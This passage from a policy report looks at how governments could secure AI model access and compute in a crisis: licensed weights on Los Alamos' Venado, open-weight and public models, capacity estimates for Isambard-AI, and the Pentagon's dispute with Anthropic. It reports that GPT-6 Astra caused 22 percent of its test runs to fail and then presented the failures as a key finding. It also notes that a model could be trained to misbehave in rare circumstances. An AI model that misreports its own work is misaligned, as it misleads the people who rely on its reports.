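For policy analysis, a bigger problem is who can use the model. The Energy Department owns Venado and would also advise an American president on a diesel shortage. But its fuel analysts don't work at the weapons laboratories and seem to have no right to use the model. They would need clearances and accounts, and would be joining an already crowded service. Neither the laboratory nor OpenAI has described any procedure for giving them priority over other users in an emergency.

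When Los Alamos moved Venado to a classified network, it also cut off a number of scientific projects that were still running on the machine. A government that wants one machine for both secret analysis and open research will have to choose between them, because a machine can't easily move back and forth between classified and open networks.

### A frontier model that stayed put

OpenAI released GPT-5 three weeks before Los Alamos announced that o3 was running on the classified network. In a May 2026 letter urging Congress to pay for more such capacity, OpenAI's head of global affairs called o3 "then-frontier" (Lehane, 2026). Neither OpenAI nor the laboratory seems to have announced a replacement, though they might have replaced o3 without saying so because the machine is classified. If not, the laboratory's scientists are using a model that is about twenty months old.

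This would make Venado's model older than the free alternatives. Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models lag the best closed models by four months, so an open-weight model the laboratory downloaded today would be roughly as good as the best closed models of August 2026, well over a year after o3.

In July, NNSA (2026) presented plans for two more supercomputers at Los Alamos, Mission and Vision, which will use Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin chips. Mission is for weapons work and Vision is for more open science, so Vision should make up for some of the research that Venado's move displaced. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Improving Time-To-Insight for National Security Science with ATS-5, Called Mission* (2026) estimates that a Rubin chip will run AI models 10 to 15 times as fast as Venado's chips do. One section of Mission, called Starlight, is specifically for frontier-model inference. It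 links 72 chips so they can share memory, which suits models too large for a few chips.

Starlight was due to arrive in November 2026, and the rest of Mission is due in September 2027. The laboratory plans to begin classified production in March 2028, sixteen months after the first delivery was due. Frontier developers will probably release several generations of models in that time, and the laboratory still has to arrange for someone to supply a model.

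### What OpenAI can withhold

OpenAI and the laboratories have announced their agreement but apparently have not published the contract, so its limits are only partly known. For nuclear security work, OpenAI promised "careful and selective review of use cases" and safety advice from its researchers with security clearances. That wording implies that OpenAI has a say in which nuclear projects use the model. It does not specify whether the company can veto a project, or whether it reviews other national security work in the same way.

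After delivering o3's weights, OpenAI would have trouble enforcing a decision to withdraw the model. It could cut off an internet customer overnight, but it can't remotely disable weights on an isolated machine. A contract might require the laboratory to delete them, but OpenAI would have to rely on the laboratory or a court to ensure that happened. The government's access to o3 is therefore much more secure than it would be through a subscription.

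OpenAI's power lies mainly in deciding whether to supply the next model. The published terms contain no promise to deliver newer models, and the company could decline because of a dispute over uses, fear of theft or the demands of the installation on its engineers' time. In December 2025, OpenAI's *Deepening our collaboration with the U.S. Department of Energy* (2025) announced a memorandum with the Energy Department that creates "a path" to possible follow-on agreements but does not require anyone to deliver anything.

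The US might also block a foreign government from getting the weights. In June 2026, a US order blocked foreign access to Anthropic's newest models, which were offered as a service. The US government would presumably scrutinize a transfer of weights at least as closely, because it could not turn them off afterward.

### The Genesis Mission

The Energy Department signed that memorandum as part of the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order in November 2025. The mission aims to use AI to double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade. The department reached agreements with 24 organizations that December (Department of Energy, *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations*, 2025). By July 2026, the mission's consortium included all 17 of the department's national laboratories and 41 companies, nonprofits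 and philanthropies (Department of Energy, 2026).

In July, the department counted over $800 million in commitments from the companies. In October, the White House announced that 11 partners would give $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits, including $1 billion from Nvidia, $500 million from AMD and $200 million from OpenAI (Wilkinson, 2026, *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*). OpenAI's earlier gift to the National AI Research Resource was about $1 million. The dollar figures probably overstate what the companies are giving up, since a developer that values credits at its usual prices spends less than that to provide them.

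The Genesis Mission greatly extends the laboratories' access to closed models, but most of this access looks weaker than the arrangement on Venado. The partners are offering credits, cloud infrastructure and model access, and none of the announcements describes a second delivery of frontier weights to a government machine. Scientists with credits use a company's service on the company's terms. If a chip shortage returned, the developer could slow the service or let the credits run out, much as several cloud companies paused their gifts to the National AI Research Resource.

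The mission is also meant for science. More than a dozen federal agencies have joined, so their researchers may benefit, but the mission does not entitle a policy office to advice on rationing.

The Department of Energy's work on open-weight models might matter more to a policy office in the long run. In May 2026, the department chose Reflection AI, an American company that wants to build the country's best open-weight models, as a model provider for the national laboratories, according to Axios' *Reflection AI to power Genesis Mission* (2026). In July, it announced a joint project with another American company, Arcee AI, to build Genesis-Science-1, an open-weight model for scientific research. In August, it invited companies, universities and research institutions to contribute to more such models (Department of Energy, 2026).

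Genesis-Science-1 is only partly a public model. According to Arcee AI's *Genesis-Science-1* (2026), the company has secured the computing power and will train the model, while the department and its laboratories work with it on the science. But the partners plan to release the weights, so any agency could then run the model without asking Arcee or the department.

### How far behind open-weight models are

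A government can start using an open-weight model much faster than Los Alamos got o3. Its engineers download the files, check them, and load them onto the chips, which can take a few days if the machine and the security approvals are ready. They can keep the copy forever, adapt it to their own documents, and run it on a network with no outside connection, so the developer can't find out what they ask it.

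A government that runs models on its own machines usually gives up some capability, but Epoch AI's four-month gap hardly matters for much of a ministry's work. Britain's Consult tool worked adequately in 2025 with GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and today's open-weight models should have no trouble with the same task. The gap would matter more in checking a complicated rationing plan, where a better model might find a flaw that a slightly older one misses.

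There are two reasons to be careful with the figure. First, it comes from benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. Developers can tune a model to do well on these, so an open-weight model that nearly matches a closed one on benchmarks may do less well when given three hundred pages of conflicting reports about fuel stocks. Second, a gap in months doesn't measure the difference in what the models can do. If progress speeds up, that difference can grow even while open-weight models stay four months behind.

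A government that runs an open-weight model on its own machine also takes on the work of watching for misuse and fixing faults, which a company does when it runs its own model. Argonne National Laboratory, which hosts the Genesis open models project, says that the institution responsible for the work must still design and enforce the controls. A ministry without its own AI engineers would have to hire them or pay a contractor.

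### Chinese models and American rules

Most of the strongest open-weight models come from Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba (Qwen) and Moonshot AI (Kimi). Epoch AI's four-month gap therefore applies only to governments willing to use Chinese models. The gap is longer for other governments, though it is hard to say by how much.

Section 1532 of the defense authorization act for fiscal 2026 requires the Pentagon to keep AI from DeepSeek and its parent company, High-Flyer, off its systems, and forbids contractors to use it in their work for the department. The section can also cover AI from other companies with ties to China, and it allows exceptions for purposes such as research and testing. The ban depends on who developed the model, so it applies even if the model runs offline on an American computer.

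The section covers the Defense Department but not the Energy Department, which owns Venado, or civilian agencies in general. An agency can still impose its own ban. Several states, including Texas, New York and Virginia, barred DeepSeek from government devices in early 2025.

Many of these bans respond to the risk of sending data to China, which running the model on a government machine would remove. DeepSeek's app sends users' questions to servers in China, but the company's models can also run on an isolated computer that sends nothing out. A developer could still train a model to behave badly in rare circumstances, such as when it writes software for a military customer, and nobody can yet reliably rule this out by inspecting the weights. Chinese developers must also follow their government's rules on political content. Those rules would hardly affect a summary of British trucking regulations,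 but if the closed strait were the Taiwan Strait, a ministry should not rely on a Chinese model's estimate of how long Beijing would keep it closed without at least comparing it with another model's.

American agencies can use open-weight models from American companies. OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in August 2025, and Reflection and Arcee want to fill the remaining gap in American open-weight models. "A country cannot lead in AI if everything it leads in is closed," said Mark McQuade, Arcee's chief executive, when the Genesis project was announced. McQuade has a commercial interest in this argument, but his point is fair. A rule against Chinese weights restricts an agency much less if it has a good American model to use instead.

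### Models trained by public institutions

Switzerland has gone furthest toward a fully public model. In September 2025, the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre and two federal universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, released Apertus, which they had trained on the public supercomputer Alps. It comes in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights). The team excluded websites from the training data if their owners had opted out of AI training. It published the weights, the training code and the means to reconstruct the training data. Outsiders can therefore check how the model was made, which they can't do with most open-weight models.

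A rough calculation shows what this takes. Training requires about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token of text. Apertus's larger version learned from 15 trillion tokens:

6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion ≈ 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations

Alps, like Venado, uses Grace Hopper chips. If each chip performs 300 trillion useful operations a second, the training run would take about 5.8 million chip-hours, or 95 days on all of Venado. A government can easily afford the run, which would cost about $17 million at $3 per chip-hour, excluding salaries, data preparation and preliminary experiments.

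Apertus was well short of the frontier when it came out. In its developers' tests of general knowledge and language, the larger version scored about the same as Llama 3.1, an open-weight model of the same size that Meta had released more than a year earlier, in July 2024. It was weaker at mathematics and programming, and it was not a reasoning model like o3. Its strength is languages, because its training text covered more than a thousand of them and was about 40 percent non-English. That would help a ministry reading foreign reports on earlier fuel shortages, though almost any leading model would be better for the rationing plan itself.

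People can use Apertus without owning any chips. The Public AI Inference Utility, a nonprofit service, offers it free over the internet, and the telecom company Swisscom offers it to Swiss businesses. An official could open an account in minutes, faster than any supercomputer program in Europe or the United States grants access. But the nonprofit service has relied on donated computing, so a ministry could not count on it during a shortage, and a ministry should not send secret material to any public website.

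The American weapons laboratories have tried a more specialized model. Siva Rajamanickam, who leads the project at Sandia, says that commercial models "often fall short" on the laboratories' questions because the developers have never seen the relevant data. *Three national security laboratories, one AI model* (Sandia Lab News, 2025) describes a prototype called Chandler, which the laboratories trained without sharing their data with one another. Each laboratory trained a copy on its own files. Software then averaged the three sets of weights and sent the result back to each laboratory for the next round.

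Tax, energy and customs departments that cannot share their records could train a model this way. But the laboratories have not published test results for Chandler and are still working on how to stop it from memorizing the secret data. For a week-long crisis, it would be simpler to give an ordinary model the relevant documents along with the question.

Some specialists doubt that governments should train language models. Glenn Lockwood, a supercomputing expert who left a federal computing center and later joined Microsoft, argues that government will "never catch up." He says that public budgets swing from year to year, AI companies hire away the staff, and paying customers push companies harder than researchers push a public laboratory. He adds that researchers can put up with a supercomputer that arrives six months late, while AI companies make fortunes on a lead of a few months. Apertus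 supports his view about frontier models. Lockwood still sees a public role in safety, security and AI for science. A model that anyone can inspect also has some value, even if it is a year or two behind.

### Choosing between them

| | Licensed weights | Open weights | Publicly trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | o3 on Venado | Qwen, gpt-oss | Apertus |
| Capability when new | At or near the frontier | About four months behind at best | More than a year behind |
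| Independence | Government keeps its copy, but the developer controls replacements and may review uses | Government keeps its copy, but future releases depend on companies | Public institutions control the data, training and release |
| Main cost | Negotiation, secure delivery and any license fee | Engineers to test and run it | A new training run for every generation |
| How it falls behind | A month every month until the developer delivers another | Stays about four months behind if the government keeps replacing it | Until public institutions train another |

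A licensed model is the best available at first, but how long it stays ahead depends on how often the developer replaces it. Suppose a government installs a new open-weight model every four months. If each one is four months behind the frontier when installed and eight months behind when replaced, the government is six months behind on average. A licensed model that starts at the frontier gives the same average if the developer replaces it once a year. If the developer replaces it less often, the government would on average be better off with open-weight models. If o3 has had no successor on Venado since May 2025, it passed the one-year mark in the spring of 2026.

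A government negotiating a license should therefore care more about the delivery schedule than about which model it receives first. It could ask for a new model every six months, a fixed period for security checks, and the right to keep using the model it already has if the two sides have a dispute. OpenAI or Anthropic might refuse, particularly for a machine outside the United States.

The energy ministry could have an open-weight model ready in the meantime. It would need to test the model on past decisions whose outcomes it knows, such as those made during fuel shortages, and repeat the tests whenever it installed a new version. This is modest work for a few engineers and analysts, and it would be useful even if the ministry later got a license for a closed model, because the same tests would show whether that model was worth the trouble.

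## How much analysis one public supercomputer could produce

Isambard-AI, the British research machine, has 5,448 Grace Hopper chips. Suppose the energy ministry had some of them for its week of deciding on diesel rationing, and ran an open-weight model on them. Its daily output would be:

reports per day = chips × share reserved × utilization × tokens per second per chip × 86,400 ÷ tokens per report

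Utilization is the fraction of the chips' capacity that goes to useful work, and 86,400 is the number of seconds in a day. Only the number of chips is certain. The share reserved is a political choice, utilization depends on how steadily the analysts send work, and the last two inputs need estimates.

### Tokens per second

The best starting point is Epoch AI's model of how fast Nvidia's newer GB200 chips run Kimi K2.6, a Chinese open-weight model with a trillion parameters. Epoch considers a rack of 72 linked chips serving a batch of B users at once, each of whom sends an 8,000-token prompt and gets a 1,000-token answer. The arithmetic takes about 1.5 milliseconds per user. Moving data in and out of memory takes about 869 milliseconds for the weights, however many users there are, plus half a millisecond per user. Both go on at the same time, so the slower one sets the pace:

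time per batch ≈ the larger of 1.5B and 869 + 0.5B milliseconds

With 10 users, the rack spends nearly all its time fetching weights and produces about 11,000 tokens a second. With 869 users, it spends as long computing as fetching weights and produces about 670,000 tokens a second. Adding more users beyond that makes everyone wait longer without increasing total output.

Epoch fitted its model to 111 test runs of Kimi K2.5, the previous version, and found that the chips achieved about 65 percent of their peak arithmetic speed and 30 percent of their peak memory speed. It also allowed for a common technique in which a small language model drafts several tokens ahead and the large one checks them together. With these adjustments, Epoch estimated 400,000 tokens a second per rack, or about 5,600 per chip.

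Isambard-AI uses Grace Hopper chips, which are a generation older than the GB200. By Nvidia's specifications, a Grace Hopper has about half the memory speed of a GB200 and about a fifth of its peak arithmetic speed at the low precision that Epoch AI assumes. Assuming that it also generates tokens at a fifth of the GB200's rate gives 1,100 tokens a second per chip. This estimate could be too high. Epoch has found that chips can differ much more in inference than their raw speed suggests, and Isambard-AI links its chips tightly only in groups of four, while the GB200 rack links all 72.

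Prompt length affects output even more than the chip does. If output falls as steeply as in Epoch's worldwide estimates as prompts get longer, a Grace Hopper would produce about 330 tokens a second with 25,000-token prompts and 28 with 128,000-token prompts.

These figures may be too low for agents. In Epoch's model, the server processes every prompt from scratch, but an agent rereads mostly the same material at each step, and a server can cache the processed version. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026), a benchmark of software-writing agents, reports that the cache supplied at least 95 percent of what the agents reread. A ministry whose agents repeatedly reread the same draft regulations and stock figures should see some of that benefit.

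### Tokens per report

A report here means an options paper or a red-team memo of a few thousand words, together with the reading and reasoning behind it. In the middle case, the agent makes 200 requests to the model and gets 1,000 tokens back each time, for a total of 200,000 tokens, or about 150,000 words. Nearly all of those words are notes, search queries and abandoned drafts.

This number is a guess. A simple briefing might need only 50,000 tokens, while a difficult paper might need a million, roughly what Epoch AI estimates the average Meta employee used in a day.

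| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens in each prompt | 128,000 | 25,000 | 8,000 |
| Tokens per second per chip | 28 | 330 | 1,100 |
| Utilization | 30% | 50% | 70% |
| Tokens per report | 1 million | 200,000 | 50,000 |
| Reports per day, 1% of the machine | 40 | 3,900 | 72,000 |
| Reports per day, 10% | 400 | 39,000 | 720,000 |
| Reports per day, 100% | 4,000 | 390,000 | 7.2 million |

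For example, the middle case with a tenth of the machine is:

5,448 × 0.10 × 0.50 × 330 × 86,400 ÷ 200,000 ≈ 39,000

The high case is about 1,800 times the low one. Prompt length accounts for a factor of 39, tokens per report for 20, and utilization for only 2.3. The ministry's own engineers could shorten the prompts by having the software find the relevant ten pages of a submission, so that the model doesn't have to read all three hundred at every step.

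A bigger share of the machine produces more reports at once but doesn't finish any single report sooner. Epoch assumes that each user gets at least 35 tokens a second. At that speed, an agent working sequentially needs about an hour and a half for a 200,000-token report and eight hours for a million-token one. In the middle case, the ministry could read a first version, change the question and get a second version in the same morning. In the low case, it would get about one version per working day, unless it could split the work among several agents.

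### The same output in money

Prices offer a rough check on these estimates. In November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) valued its median researcher's use of AI agents at $2,400 a day at list prices, eight times the $300 reported for the Apple engineers. At OpenAI's rate, agents for a hundred analysts would cost a ministry $1.7 million for the week.

By Epoch AI's figures, $300 buys about 25 million output tokens from Kimi K2.6, or $12 per million. That rate appears to include the cost of prompts of about 8,000 tokens. With prompts of that length and 50 percent utilization, all of Isambard-AI would produce about 259 billion tokens a day, worth $3.1 million at the same rate. That would be enough for about 1,300 people each using $2,400 worth of tokens a day. A tenth of the machine would support 130 people, and a hundredth would support 13.

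Counting tokens instead of dollars gives a much larger number of people, because OpenAI's researchers presumably use models that cost more than Kimi. OpenAI's own prices would be the right ones to use, but those of Anthropic, its closest rival, are enough for a rough estimate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, quotes a price for Claude Fable 5.2 of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. At those rates, $2,400 buys about 23 million output tokens with 8,000-token prompts. Isambard-AI could provide that many Kimi tokens to each of about 11,000 people.

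The lower figure is better for planning. Customers pay nearly nine times as much for a Fable token as for a Kimi token. Some of the difference is profit, but much of it is presumably because Fable does better work. Using the lower figure, a ministry that wanted 100 analysts to use AI as heavily as OpenAI's median researcher would need about 8 percent of the machine.

OpenAI's data also suggest that 200,000 tokens may be too few for a serious report. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), OpenAI's researchers each used an average of 5.7 agent workdays per day, counting eight hours of running time as a workday. Dividing $2,400 by 5.7 gives roughly $420 per agent workday, an approximation because it mixes a median with an average. With 25,000-token prompts at Fable's prices, $420 buys about 1.75 million output tokens, or more if the developer charges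 less for cached material.

If an agent needs a full workday to write a good options paper, 1 percent of Isambard-AI would produce about 440 papers a day with middle-case assumptions otherwise, rather than 3,900. The comparison with agents doing AI research isn't exact, because those agents write a lot of code and may spend hours waiting for experiments to finish. But it still moves the most likely answer toward the low case.

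### Next to the developers' machines

A national supercomputer is tiny by the standards of the AI industry. Epoch AI counted 3.4 million GB200 and similar GB300 chips in the world at the end of 2025, which made up about 40 percent of all AI computing capacity. If each of Isambard-AI's Grace Hopper chips does a fifth of the work of a GB200, the whole machine is equivalent to about 1,100 GB200s, or 0.03 percent of the 3.4 million. A developer with 1 percent of those chips would have had the capacity of about 30 Isambard-AIs, and the gap has widened since then.

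In the spring, Google claimed to be processing 1.2 billion tokens a second across its products. Epoch AI estimates that about 130 million of those were output. Isambard-AI running at full capacity with short prompts would produce about 6 million a second, less than a twentieth as many. This comparison somewhat understates Isambard-AI's relative capacity, because Google serves much of its traffic with models smaller than Kimi. But it also leaves out all the chips that Google uses for training and research.

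So a government with one such machine could not replace a developer's service for the whole country, or even for the whole civil service if every official used AI as heavily as OpenAI's researchers do. But it could produce enough analysis for a ministry's crisis team of a few dozen people, for whom the quality of the reports would matter more than the quantity.

### How good the reports would be

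The closest thing to a direct test comes from Epoch AI, whose staff research and write about AI. In its October 2026 round, it gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, covering graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on data centers, and research design. Each model received about as much background as a new employee would, along with a workspace and a Google account, and had one attempt at each task with no human help.

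Epoch then scored the results against a rubric of what an employee's work would have to get right. A score of 100 percent would mean Epoch could safely hand the task over. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with averages of 65 percent.

In November, Epoch published results for newer models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), which reports that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 percent, although they score about the same on Epoch's index of benchmark results. On one task, analyzing a data center, two of the Claude models met the standard Epoch would accept from a contractor. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings.

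A score of 65 percent does not mean that 65 of every 100 reports are fit to use, so it would be wrong to multiply the number of reports by 0.65 or 0.82. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) write in *We tried to automate Epoch* that they would have rejected or sent back every one of the tasks scored if a person had submitted it. The third of the work that earned no credit may also be the hard part. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22 percent of the runs could not return an answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing.

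The same kind of mistake could be serious in the diesel analysis. An agent that failed to open the stock records for a fifth of the country's depots might conclude that those depots were empty and recommend rationing, and anyone who didn't check the records would see nothing wrong with the report.

Isambard-AI's reports would probably be worse than those in Epoch's test, because the best performers there were closed models, which it can't run. In the October round, Epoch AI found that open-weight models struggled even with well-defined tasks such as coding and data analysis, where the closed models were strongest. It also estimated that the best open-weight model was six to seven months behind the closed ones in cybersecurity, compared with four months in general ability. This weakness should shrink with time. Epoch AI finds that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster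 than the price of any earlier transformative technology, and much of the fall comes from better models, which would run on Isambard-AI's existing chips.

Epoch's test is also harder than ordinary use because it gives an agent only one attempt, while a ministry's analysts would correct its plan, point it to the right data and send back weak drafts. Some of Epoch's tasks, such as designing a chart in the house style, have little to do with fuel policy. Epoch has already dropped basic chart-making from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work.

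OpenAI's experience is more encouraging, though the company has an interest in the result. The Rundown AI reports that OpenAI's agents completed an estimated 46 percent of delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March, and 35 percent of those that would take four to eight hours, up from 13 percent. Part of the rise may reflect researchers getting better at choosing what to delegate. An options paper probably belongs in the longer group. If about a third of the papers were completed, someone would still have to identify which ones.

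### The people who check

Neither Epoch nor OpenAI reports how many hours people spent checking, so suppose, for illustration, that a policy analyst needs two hours to check a report properly by reading it, opening its main sources and redoing the important calculations. Twenty analysts working eight-hour days could check 80 reports a day. In the middle case, 1 percent of Isambard-AI would produce 3,900 reports a day, and checking them all would take nearly a thousand analysts. Even in the low case, checking 40 reports a day would take ten analysts.

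Repairing the mistakes takes longer than finding them. If an analyst needs 16 hours to write an options paper from scratch, but only 6 to check and repair an AI draft, the 20 analysts would finish about 27 papers a day instead of 10. That figure doesn't depend on the number of chips. If checking and repairing also took 16 hours, the ministry would gain nothing from the machine. This could happen if the analyst had to redo the research to find the errors.

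A gain of two or three times seems plausible for people who know their subject. In a survey of 101 people at OpenAI, described by The Rundown AI, the median respondent said they would give up 40 percent of their team's headcount for three months' access to frontier agents. That implies six people with agents are worth about ten without them, a gain of 1.7 times. OpenAI's researchers also complained about "AI slop" and the agents' poor research judgment, so even expert users with the best models spend time sorting good work from bad.

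The ministry could use some of the extra output without reading all of it. It could run a forecast of the strait's reopening 500 times with different assumptions and look at the spread of dates. It could also have the model write 50 versions of each paper and pass on only the best. But picking the best takes judgment, and Hong found that the models preferred their own output to better human work. People would have to make at least some of the choices themselves, or test the model's choices against their own before relying on them.

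The daily totals in the table are therefore not worth much as predictions, since a different guess about prompts or report length can change them a hundredfold. The amount of computing that a crisis team could actually use is much less sensitive. To keep 20 analysts supplied with 80 reports a day, the ministry would need:

- just over one chip's worth of output in the middle case, though the model's 500 gigabytes of weights would not fit on fewer than six of Isambard-AI's 96-gigabyte chips
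- about 10 chips if each report takes a full agent workday
- about 110 chips, or 2 percent of the machine, in the low case

If the low case still overestimated the chips' speed by a factor of five, the team would need a tenth of Isambard-AI. Without that error, twenty departments with teams of the same size would need about 40 percent of the machine in the low case, so a crisis involving the whole government could still strain it. A single ministry would do better to ask for about a hundred chips all year round, with a tested model already loaded and analysts who use it every week, than for the right to take over the whole machine in an emergency.

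## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic and the power to compel supply

A government without its own chips or models could order a company to supply them. In the United States, the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, gives the president broad power to direct private industry for national defense. In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use it against Anthropic, which would not let the military use its Claude models for every lawful purpose. He blacklisted the company instead, so the Pentagon's power to compel an AI company to supply it remains untested, although the dispute has tested its power to stop buying from one.

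### From a contract to a blacklist

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The company's terms prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, which attack targets without a person making the decision. The Pentagon accepted those limits at first. But in January 2026, Hegseth gave his department 180 days to put "any lawful use" language into all its AI contracts, according to law professor Alan Rozenshtein's *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic* (2026).

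On Tuesday, February 24, Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and threatened to invoke the Act. He set a deadline of 5:01 p.m. that Friday, according to ASIS International's *Anthropic Refuses Pentagon Demand to Remove AI Security and Safety Guardrails*. Amodei refused on Thursday, writing that the company could not "in good conscience" agree.

On Friday, the administration apparently gave up on using the Act and moved to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label that lets the Pentagon keep a supplier's products out of its systems. Lawfare reported that Hegseth allowed six months for the changeover. President Trump banned Anthropic across the government, and Hegseth told military contractors to stop doing any business with it. Rozenshtein had already noted that the two threats were hard to reconcile, since one implied that Claude was too risky to use and the other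 that it was too important to go without.

### What each side wanted

The Pentagon did not think a supplier should decide which lawful uses to allow, and it also worried about reliability. According to the court opinion described in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026), restrictions that Anthropic builds into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. The two sides had also argued over whether the contract allowed the military to use Claude in an overseas operation then under way. Hegseth warned that important operations could fail because of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly," as the court put it.

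The government also complained about ideology. Notebookcheck quotes a Pentagon statement that the department must not use models with ideological "tuning," and Trump and Hegseth accused Anthropic of endangering American lives with ideological posturing.

Anthropic replied that it had always believed operational decisions belong to the military. It called its two exceptions narrow and said that, to its knowledge, they had not hindered the armed forces' use of its models. In its view, today's AI is not reliable enough to control weapons without human oversight, and mass domestic surveillance violates fundamental rights. Anthropic also offered to work with the Pentagon to make these systems more reliable, but says the Pentagon did not accept.

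The Pentagon's two main complaints called for different remedies. Dropping the contract terms would have settled who decides how Claude is used, but it would not have made Claude any less likely to refuse a task. A refusal that Anthropic has trained into Claude can shut the model down in the middle of an operation, whereas a contract term only gives the company grounds to object.

### Two courts

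Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two different laws, so the company sued in two courts. In August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one designation, finding that the administration had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety. She also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. On September 25, the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit voted two to one to uphold the other designation, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

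The Washington majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view that keeping Claude in its systems was a security risk. Unlike Lin, it concluded that Hegseth acted because Anthropic had rejected a contract term he considered essential, not because the company favors more regulation of AI. CCIA, a technology trade association, objects in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widens what counts as a supply chain risk and leaves contractors less sure of their position.

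On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Anthropic argues in its petition that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even those that have shown no hostility, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree to rehear the case. In three major cases since 2018, the full court has reversed panels that sided with the executive.

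Under these rulings, the military and its contractors can't use Claude for Pentagon work, but civilian agencies can. In September, the Pentagon expected to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*), although the National Security Agency, which is part of the department, kept using one. Even a fast-tracked move would have taken about seven months. An energy ministry that had built its diesel analysis around one company's model would have less to move, but it would have only a week to move it and repeat its tests and security approvals.

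### What the Defense Production Act allows

The Act's main power has two parts. The first, priority, lets the government mark a contract as a rated order, which the company must fill before its ordinary orders. Federal agencies regularly place rated orders, including for software and IT services. Rozenshtein explains that a rated order would require Anthropic to serve the government first, with the same product everyone else buys.

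Under the other part, which goes much further, the president can require a company to accept a contract and can allocate "materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions he considers necessary for national defense. During the Korean War, the government used the allocation power to divide aluminum and copper between military and civilian production. In an AI shortage, it could in principle order every large cloud company to set aside 5 percent of its chips. But presidents have barely used the power since Korea, according to James Baker, a former chief judge of the military appeals court whose research Rozenshtein cites. The main exception was the pandemic, when the Trump and Biden administrations redirected medical supplies.

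The government pays for what it orders, normally at the company's usual price. Commerce Department rules let a company reject a rated order if the buyer won't meet its regular terms of sale or payment, unless the department directs otherwise. The Act also protects the company from liability to customers whose orders it delays to comply, but the government does not compensate those customers. Taking a hundred chips from a cloud company would hardly affect its customers, but taking a tenth of its capacity during a shortage would significantly harm many of them.

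The Act's definition of "national defense" extends beyond the armed forces to energy production, homeland security, emergency preparedness and the protection of critical infrastructure. Farber (2026) points out in *Would You Believe That, by Law, Renewables are a National Defense Priority?* that the law makes even renewable energy a national defense priority. In October 2026, the Trump administration turned to the Act for money to increase gasoline and diesel production, according to CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act*, though experts doubted it would help. Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, objects to this "ever-expanding definition of national defense" and to presidents of both parties using the Act to subsidize favored industries.

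A diesel shortage would therefore fit easily, and the Energy Department is one of the agencies that can place rated orders. Analysis of a shortage is a less certain fit, because the department's lawyers would have to argue that comparing rationing schemes is directly related to energy production or emergency preparedness. That argument seems reasonable for fuel but much weaker for a pension crisis, for example.

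Congress also has to keep renewing the Act, whose compulsory powers were due to expire on September 30, 2026. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), part of the August text of a stopgap funding bill, moved that date to December 11. The president signed the bill in early September, according to GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*, and the administration's use of the Act in October suggests that the extension took effect.

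The threat to Anthropic may have made the Act harder to renew. In February, Senators Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim warned that using the Act against American companies would "shatter the bipartisan consensus" behind it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026).

### Chip time, model access and retraining

The Act's reach depends on what the government demands. Chip time is the easiest case because cloud companies already rent out chips by the hour. With a rated order, the government would get an existing service sooner, on the usual terms. Rozenshtein considers this kind of priority well established, and nobody contested it in the dispute. A department that got the chips could run an open-weight model on them.

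Access to an existing model is just as straightforward if the government accepts the developer's terms, but the Pentagon did not accept Anthropic's. To get Claude without the two restrictions, it could have argued that the model and its weights would stay the same and only the contract would change. It could also have pointed to the president's power to allocate services on any conditions he considers necessary. Anthropic could have answered that its restrictions are part of the service and that it doesn't sell unrestricted Claude to anyone. Charlie Bullock, another lawyer who has studied the Act and AI, thinks neither argument is "a slam dunk." Rozenshtein thinks the breadth of the allocation power somewhat favors the government.

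Most policy analysis would avoid this problem. Anthropic's exceptions don't cover forecasting fuel stocks, for example, so an energy department could order Claude for that on the standard terms. The department would have more trouble demanding an unreleased model. The default rule lets a company refuse to supply an item it doesn't sell, and a developer could argue that this includes a model it is still testing. A developer that sells only online access could make the same objection to handing over a model's weights. OpenAI would find that harder to argue because it has already delivered o3's weights to Los Alamos.

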